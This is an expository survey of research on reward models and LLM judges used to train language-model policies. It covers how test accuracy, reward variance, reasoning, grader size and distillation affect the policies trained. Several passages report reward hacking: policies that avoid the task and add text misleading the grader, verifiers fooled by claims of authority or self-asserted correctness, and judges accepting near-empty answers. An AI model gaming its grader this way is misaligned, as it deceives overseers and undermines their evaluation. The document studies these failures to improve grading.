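Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models of differing quality from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the gold grader and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

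(gain in gold score from optimising the proxy) / (gain in gold score from optimising the gold grader itself)

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. On mathematics questions, accuracy predicted best-of-N results moderately well (0.61) but PPO results hardly at all (0.15).

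Testing the proxies on answers from the policy's starting model raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N, to 0.64. The quality of the test answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative test pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO pushes the policy towards high-quality answers, so the proxy has to rank those correctly.

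In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between the two uses. They scored 113 reward models on a new test that mostly involves picking the one good answer out of four. They then had each model choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The two sets of results correlated closely (0.87).

In PPO, the reward model's test score mattered much less. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO, and DPO on the same preference data raised that average to 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but the decent reward models, whose test scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, all brought the policy to about the DPO level.

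Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which Malik and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares a base model with the policy but was fine-tuned differently. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers conclude that a good test score is necessary but not sufficient for good results. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than simply download the model.

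Accuracy may still be the best simple measure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures with people's votes on policies trained by DPO, and accuracy predicted the votes best. Low-end estimates of a reward model's performance often predicted the votes better than its average performance did, which would make sense if training exploits a grader's weak spots. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between test accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It reports that its own test, built around individual users' preferences, predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks.

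### Scores must separate the policy's own answers

Accuracy depends only on whether a grader ranks answers correctly, not on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a grader with perfect accuracy gives terrible answers 0.1 and good ones either 0.90 or 0.91. If the policy already writes only good answers, its rewards differ by just 0.01, and ordinary policy-gradient updates will be tiny. A grader that scored those same answers 0.3 and 0.9 would produce updates 60 times as large, even if it misjudged the terrible answers that the policy never writes.

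Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this argument precise. They define reward variance as the variance of a grader's scores over the answers that the policy samples for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the grader is. The proof shows that a low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy hardly changes. The bound applies to both the gold and proxy scores, since such a policy cannot improve much on either.

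To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several graders, using an existing reward model as the gold grader. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth, artificial grader ranked all answers exactly as the gold grader did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the graders on the same overall scale, so the variances in the table reflect how well each one separates the policy's answers.

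| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold grader | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold grader, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed grader raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an ordinary proxy worked better than the gold grader. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed grader, which is artificial, and the sample is very small. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best,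 with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy still mattered in longer training, when the gains from proxies levelled off and could reverse. In another experiment, an inaccurate public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold score. The best grader also varied with the policy, because a grader can separate one policy's typical answers well and another's badly.

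GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a gap of 0.01 in one group can end up as large as a gap of 0.6 in another. But this enlarges random variation in the scores by the same factor, so closely spaced scores remain a problem when the grader is noisy. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests this as one reason a judge did poorly when used to train a policy to write plans for another model to carry out. The average score fell from 54.9% to 51.5% when a prompted 7-billion-parameter judge replaced a reward model trained for the task.

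*RRC* (2026) reports a related problem with graders that generate text. One such grader ranked answers much better than a scalar reward model with the same 3-billion-parameter base and the same preference data, but it was only marginally better at supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between how the grader is trained, which is to compare two answers, and how reinforcement learning uses it, which is to treat the probability of its verdict as a score.

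### Reasoning judges trained on a gold grader's reasoning

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning makes a judge better at training policies as well as more accurate. Their gold grader, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length before scoring answers to a broad mix of user instructions. Its scores provided about 164,000 training examples for judges built from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold grader's, and mainly reduced the number of badly formatted outputs.

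The researchers used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, much as larger proxies did for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

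The gold score kept improving with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained with it still got worse late in training.

The judges' static accuracy was a poor predictor of these differences. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold grader on the test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

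| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with distillation | 85.94 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with distillation | 89.34 | High |

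The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics that the gold grader had written for each instruction, but the policies trained with it still got low gold scores. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, but only the distilled one produced policies that the gold grader rated highly. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters gave only limited improvement, so reasoning alone was not enough.

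The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues had the gold grader reason less and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the shorter reasoning. They kept only examples where the gold grader gave the same score as it had with high reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

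Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high rewards from it soonest and overoptimized the most. Training with the medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were still worse than those trained with the high-effort judge.

A high gold score did not mean the answers were good. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the grader into approving. The gold grader's prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and adding warnings about this particular strategy did not help.

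The same outputs also did well on Arena-Hard V2, a public benchmark where a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy learned a similar kind of deception when trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%.

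The distilled judges therefore trained policies that were better only according to the gold grader. Imitating the gold grader's reasoning plausibly gave the judges its weaknesses along with its strengths. If so, a policy that learned to fool a distilled judge could also fool the gold grader.

### Reasoning judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues used a different gold grader and found the opposite ranking. They studied creative writing, using pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and readers' votes on which they preferred. Their gold grader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to name the better story without writing any reasoning, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

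Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from the gold grader's verdicts on story pairs. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the verdict directly, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for matching it. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate on the test set.

The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The pair became a training example unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The main runs lasted about 460 steps. To rate snapshots of the policies, the researchers had the gold grader compare their stories and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

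| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the non-reasoning judge's policy at its peak, in Elo points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) |
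| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) |

The non-reasoning judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval for the gap excludes zero in five of them. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons. Each setting has one run per judge, so another run could give a different gap.

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when trained with a non-reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, 1549 with one of 8 billion, and 1719 with one of 14 billion. Results improved less steadily with the size of reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter one trained a slightly better policy (1507) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1451).

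The researchers also varied the policy's size while keeping the judge at 4 billion parameters. Larger policies reached higher ratings with the non-reasoning judge. The largest policy also reached the highest peak with the reasoning judge, but much earlier than the smaller ones. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion one at about step 320 and the 8-billion one at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating then fell from its peak of 803 to 501 by step 460, while the judge's rating of it kept rising. Across all eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges and 60 with non-reasoning ones.

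Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the ratings of all 16 runs, taking each run's rating as the average over its five best snapshots. Each coefficient gives the Elo gain associated with doubling one model's size.

| Judge type | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for 16 data points, and the researchers did not test it on new runs. It suggests that judge size matters nearly as much as policy size within this range.

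More training could also make a judge more accurate without making it better at training a policy. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300, even though it was less accurate on test pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

### Explaining the conflict

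The two experiments differ in several ways, some of which are unlikely to explain their opposite results. Creative writing, for example, is not an obvious reason for reasoning judges to fail, since Liu's pointwise-trained policy got its highest Arena-Hard score there. But the policy got that score through deception, so the result shows only that training with a reasoning judge can produce a policy that wins on such prompts.

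Pairwise verdicts do not explain the conflict either. Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that compared pairs of answers, rewarding each answer by its win rate against the others in its group. Again the gold grader preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge, and the non-reasoning judge led to severe overoptimization. Badly spaced scores also cannot explain the reversal under online DPO, because DPO uses only the judge's choice between two answers. The algorithm could still matter in other ways. In DPO, some pairs produce larger updates than others, so two judges with the same error rate can train different policies if they make errors on different pairs. Neither team tested both types of judge with both algorithms.

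Training length may have contributed. The rapid rise in Liu's experiment began only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the main runs of Raychev and colleagues stopped at about 460. The step counts are not directly comparable because the steps differ in size, but the shorter runs may have ended before a policy could learn a strategy that fooled both the judge and the gold grader.

Distillation explains more of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges that had learned only from correct verdicts, without examples of the gold grader's reasoning. In Liu's experiment, policies trained with such judges also got low gold scores. So in both studies, reinforcement learning on verdicts could make a reasoning judge accurate on a test without making it a reliable source of rewards. But Liu's results don't show such judges doing worse than non-reasoning ones, so the lack of distillation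 explains why the reasoning judges had no advantage in Raychev and colleagues' study, but not why they did worse.

Raychev and colleagues could not have copied Liu's method exactly, because their gold grader wrote no reasoning to imitate. They tried distilling reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3 32B model into a 4-billion-parameter judge. The distilled judge reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for GRPO, and they did not use it in the main experiments.

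The gold grader's format could explain the reversal. In both studies, the winning judges were the ones most like the gold grader. In Liu's study, the gold grader reasoned, and the winning judges had learned from its reasoning. In the other, the gold grader gave its verdict directly, and the winning judges had learned to do the same from its verdicts. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when a policy starts writing stories unlike those in the training data, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. A gold grader and a proxy with the same format might then share those preferences, whether or not human readers would agree. The researchers have not tested this.

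Their non-reasoning judges did not clearly train policies to write better stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best snapshot began with the same line. The team also had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best snapshots in two settings, without telling it which judge had trained each policy. It chose the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%).

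That check is inconclusive about which policy wrote better stories, but it suggests that much of the measured advantage depended on which model was the grader. The Elo leads in those two settings were 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82%. A judge with the gold grader's preferences should have chosen the non-reasoning judge's policy about 60 times out of 80. Qwen3-235B chose it less often, although it used different criteria, and Elo ratings from a large pool of snapshots need not predict one match-up exactly.

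## Can a weaker grader train a stronger policy?

Larger judges generally trained better policies, but a developer training the strongest model available has no larger judge to use. The grader is then no stronger than the policy. It could still work where checking an answer is easier than finding it, but it might be good enough only at the start of training and not later, once the policy has improved. Whether a better grader can replace it depends on how fast grading ability grows compared with solving ability.

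### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check them. Large Sudoku puzzles can likewise take an enormous search to solve, while checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Trivia is different, because someone who doesn't know who designed a bridge can seldom tell whether a suggested name is correct.

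Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference in language models. A policy answers each question many times, a verifier scores the answers, and a filter keeps the ones with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the improvement from filtering:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

With p again for the policy's success rate on a question, and t and f for the verifier's true and false positive rates,

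gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (f + (t − f)p)

If the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the gap is positive exactly when t exceeds f. A noisy reward pushes training in the right direction under the same condition. If the policy never finds the right answer, the gap is zero however good the verifier is, because there are no correct answers for the filter to keep.

The gap must be small when a policy is already right most of the time, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the room left for improvement. Raising accuracy on a question from 60% to 70% gives a gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 25%, while raising it from 95% to 97% gives a gap of 2 points and a relative gap of 40%.

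The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2 models that checked their own answers to 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and 3,610 trivia questions.

| Model size | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 0.04 | 13.87 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09 | −0.07 | 29.09 | 0.79 |
| 72 billion | 8.82 | 16.99 | 41.45 | 0.28 |

Filtering raised the largest model's sudoku accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the smaller ones. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The researchers suspect that pretraining included many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku. On trivia, every model's gap was less than one point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models reasoned before judging a sudoku grid but judged the trivia answers directly.

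Later work found that there can be a gap between recognising and producing facts too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. With more training, the gap usually closed because the models learned to do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models behaved similarly on real facts. They could neither recognise nor state the most obscure facts, could recognise but not state some better-covered ones, and could do both for the best-covered ones.

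This may explain why there was no gap on trivia, if most of those questions concern facts that a model either knows well or doesn't know at all. The two studies also measure different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers. A model that recognised a fact but never produced it would show no gap in Song and colleagues' study.

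When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to a factual question, the models switched to giving that answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A grader with this flaw would reward outdated answers.

### Small graders at the start of training

Aggarwal and colleagues compared graders of very different strength on the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it for up to 1,000 steps on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based checker cannot grade reliably. None of the graders saw a reference answer, and all except the scalar reward model reasoned before scoring. The table shows the policy's average accuracy in percent on all five sets of competition problems and on the four other than HMMT24.

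| Grader | All five tests | Without HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.7 | 39.0 |
| Skywork V2 scalar reward model, 8 billion | 36.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion (same model as the policy) | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, trained as a judge | 37.8 | 39.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 41.1 | 44.6 |
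| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained on Qwen3 8B's answers | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 | 45.9 |

The HMMT24 scores look less reliable than the others. The researchers say they averaged 16 attempts at each problem, yet many of these scores are 23.3, 26.7, 30.0 or 33.3, the percentages for 7, 8, 9 or 10 correct answers out of 30. Scores from a single attempt per problem would be much noisier, and some of the differences in the middle column depend on the HMMT24 scores.

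Grades from the same model as the policy raised the policy's accuracy by 3.6 points. The grader did have an advantage, since it wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the policy trained with its long reasoning mode switched off. Grades from Llama 3.1 8B, which has more parameters but which the researchers describe as weaker, added only half a point. This was the closest the experiment came to testing whether a weaker model can train a stronger one.

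Stronger graders did better. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had no training as a judge, added 6.7 points, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b. Although gpt-oss-120b is larger, it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so its size overstates the computation behind each grade. The order changed on a separate physics test, where the policy graded by the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 17.8%, compared with 16.5% for the policy graded by the 32-billion-parameter model and 16.4% for the one graded by gpt-oss-120b.

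The best policy came from a judge trained on-policy. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from the starting policy, had gpt-oss-120b mark them as correct or incorrect, and selected about 18,800, with equal numbers of each. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to give the same verdicts. This judge trained a better policy than gpt-oss-120b did, by 2.1 points on all five tests and 2.7 without HMMT24.

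Most of that lead came from the choice of model. Without HMMT24, Qwen3-32B already led gpt-oss-120b by 2.4 points before it was trained as a judge, and the training added only 0.3. With HMMT24, the training added 1.5. The experiment shows that a 32-billion-parameter judge can beat the larger model that labelled its training data, but it gives weaker evidence that on-policy training was the reason.

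A reference answer should make grading easier and reduce the need for a large grader. When the graders could see one, the policy averaged 40.7% after training with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader and 41.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one. The averages are this close only because the smaller grader's policy scored ten points higher on HMMT24. On the other four tests, the larger grader's policy led by an average of 3.1 points. Even general-verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had damaged a 4-billion-parameter policy on the Principia Collection, raised this policy's average to 37.7%.

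Small graders can also do well when they have a narrower job than judging correctness. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, trained policies to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages while reasoning. The policy earned a reward for matching the known answer, another for following the format, and a third for the passages it quoted. For the third, a frozen language model, which they call the verifier, measured how much easier each passage was to predict once it had the question and the document:

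reward for a passage = 1 − (loss with the question and document) / (loss without them)

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token. If a passage containing an unusual date has a loss of 3 without the document and 0.3 with it, the reward is 0.9. An ordinary sentence whose loss falls from 1 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.4. The verifier does not check whether the answer is correct. The table shows the policies' scores on LongBench v2, a test of 503 questions about long texts.

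| Verifier | 8-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer and format rewards only) | 32.84 | 30.41 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.59 | 35.09 |
| 4 billion | 36.23 | 35.44 |
| 32 billion | 36.83 | 36.08 |

Moving from a 4-billion to a 32-billion-parameter verifier raised the larger policy's score by 0.60 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. When Yu and colleagues retested a single trained policy with three random seeds, its score ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, a difference of 1.98 points. The gain from moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was also smaller than that, at 1.64 points. The evidence that using a verifier helps is stronger, since an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the same quoting instructions but no passage reward scored only 31.81.

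*LongR* could use a small verifier because any modern language model can easily predict text from a document in its context, and because the known answers kept the main reward accurate throughout training. The paper shows how a small model can supplement an exact check, which is much easier than replacing one.

### What happens as the policy improves

A grader that works at the start of training has to catch different errors later. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how errors change with the strength of the model that makes them in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Every model then checked solutions from all 15, without seeing the correct answers.

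The stronger the model that wrote the solutions, the fewer of its errors the verifiers caught. They also accepted slightly more of its correct solutions, but this effect was much smaller. The difficulty of a problem mainly affected correct solutions, which verifiers were more likely to reject on hard problems. It had no consistent effect on how often they caught errors, so the result is not explained by strong models making a larger share of their errors on hard problems.

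The grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. When the policy is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. Training then raises the policy's success rate to 80%, but its remaining errors are subtler, and the grader accepts 40% of them. The share of accepted answers that are correct is still 90%, whereas it would have risen to 97% if the grader had kept its original error rates. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which determines the strength of the reward signal, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.

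Verification helped weak models more than strong ones. When GPT-4o filtered solutions from the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the larger model's lead shrank by 75.7%. GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did when the solutions came from strong models or the problems were very easy or very hard. Replacing a small grader with a larger one may not help much once the policy is strong.

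A second model can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that instruction tuning strengthens this trend.

A weaker grader can give a stronger training signal if it shares fewer of the policy's mistakes. For example, suppose a policy gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a grader solves each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. A strong grader also gets 10 wrong, including 5 of the same mistakes as the policy. It accepts 50% of the policy's wrong answers and 94% of its correct ones, a difference of 44 percentage points. A weaker grader gets 20 wrong but shares only 2 of the policy's mistakes. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones, a difference of 60 points. Shared mistakes are also systematic,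 so they do more harm in training than random ones.

A judge's training may not carry over to a changed policy either. Aggarwal and colleagues trained two of their 32-billion-parameter judges on answers from other models, one weaker than the policy's family and one a larger member of it. Both judges became more accurate on new answers from the models they had trained on. But policies trained with these judges were slightly worse than those trained with the untrained Qwen3-32B as judge, and they scored 1.3 points below those trained with the on-policy judge on the four tests other than HMMT24. The on-policy judge faces the same problem as the policy changes during training, because it learned only from the starting policy's answers.

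Fewer training runs are long enough to show a fixed grader failing. In Raychev and colleagues' work, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked far earlier than smaller policies trained with the same reasoning judge, which is consistent with such a failure.

### Does grading ability grow as fast as solving ability?

If each new generation of models were better at grading as well as solving problems, developers could replace an outgrown grader with a copy of the latest policy. The first measurements were encouraging. Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on school and competition mathematics. When the models reasoned before scoring their own answers, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, even though those errors were probably harder to spot.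 The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the relative gap rose at different rates in different model families.

The smallest models had almost no gap, and Llama 2 7B had none with most methods, even though these models solved some of the problems. Song and colleagues also paired different models as solver and verifier. A larger verifier increased the gap when the solver was fixed, and a larger solver reduced it when the verifier was fixed. When the verifier was smaller than the solver, the gap was not guaranteed to be positive, so selecting answers with a weak verifier could be no better than choosing at random, or even worse.

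In robotics, training a verifier can be a better use of data than training a policy. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to pick the proposed robot action that best matched an instruction. On a simulated benchmark, this brought gains of 22% on familiar tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones compared with using the same data to train the policy further. The verifier did not supply rewards for training.

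For language models, how much a more capable verifier helps depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's ability to solve problems made little difference on easy ones, since even weak verifiers did well. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved in proportion to solving ability. On hard problems, it improved only above a certain level of ability. A policy that has mastered the easier problems in its training set will learn mostly from the hard ones, where a weak grader is least useful. Alibaba's Qwen team claims that checking code has already become harder than writing it.

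Training a small model to grade does not necessarily make it a better grader. Aggarwal and colleagues' training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by ten percentage points but barely improved a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with that smaller judge also scored 1.1 points lower across all five tests than the policy graded by the untrained model, and 2.1 points lower when HMMT24 was excluded.

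Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at grading them. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters grade their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, then train on the ones they accepted. Each updated model then graded its own answers in the next round. Accuracy rose at first, but the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. By then the models could no longer tell their remaining errors from their correct answers well enough to improve further.

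The answers also became less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model did not identify its rare correct answers as correct, and came to produce wrong ones instead.

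## How do policies exploit graders, and do stronger graders resist?

A grader makes some mistakes on answers the policy would have written anyway, and others on answers the policy has learned to write because they trigger mistakes, like the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The same flaw can cause both kinds. Suppose a grader accepts a certain type of worthless answer, and the policy writes that type once in 1,000 attempts, so the flaw affects almost none of the grades at first. Each accepted answer makes similar ones more likely, and after their share doubles nine times, they make up about half of the policy's answers, while the grader's static accuracy is the same as before.

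GRPO can speed up a policy's learning to exploit the grader, because on a hard question a worthless answer that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group with a positive advantage. GRPO also makes the exploit hard to unlearn, because once the grader accepts every answer in a group, nothing pushes the policy back towards solving the problem.

### More accurate verifiers can be easier to exploit

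Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because only the strong models solved the problems with complicated answers.

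The researchers then added a language model that re-examined only the answers the rules had rejected. On the hardest dataset, this raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%. They used several such combinations to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows how each added model performed on the rejected answers, and the best average score that the policy trained with it reached on six mathematics benchmarks.

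| Model added to the rules | Accepted answers that were correct (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Policy's best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68 | 49 | 58.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 73 | 62 | 58.1 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | 90 | 86 | 57.8 |

All three models helped, but the more accurate ones did not train better policies. The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show that the run with the fine-tuned verifier collapsed. After about 450 steps, the reward from that verifier suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not. The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, and its accuracy then fell. The run with the less accurate model that had not been fine-tuned did not collapse in this way.

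Huang and colleagues then attacked the verifiers with 13 types of worthless answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made the exploited verifier more vulnerable to most of the attack types they highlight. Answers that opened with a claim of authority fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. One small mathematics model was fooled 78% of the time by answers that just asserted their own correctness. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, were the most resistant, and none of the highlighted attacks fooled them more than 1.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives an attack something to disrupt. But the xVerify models were also trained on their own set of about 190,000 verification examples, which could explain their resistance equally well.

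### Near-empty answers that strong judges accept

A large general-purpose judge can fail in the same way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy wrote only stock phrases that announce a solution, and the judge marked them correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

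The researchers tested twelve judges on questions from five benchmarks, using ten near-empty answers, some just punctuation and others announcements like these. The table shows seven of the judges. Kappa measures each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column gives each judge's highest acceptance rate for any pairing of near-empty answer and benchmark.

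| Judge | Agreement with people | Near-empty answers accepted (%) | Highest acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
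| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 0.90 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

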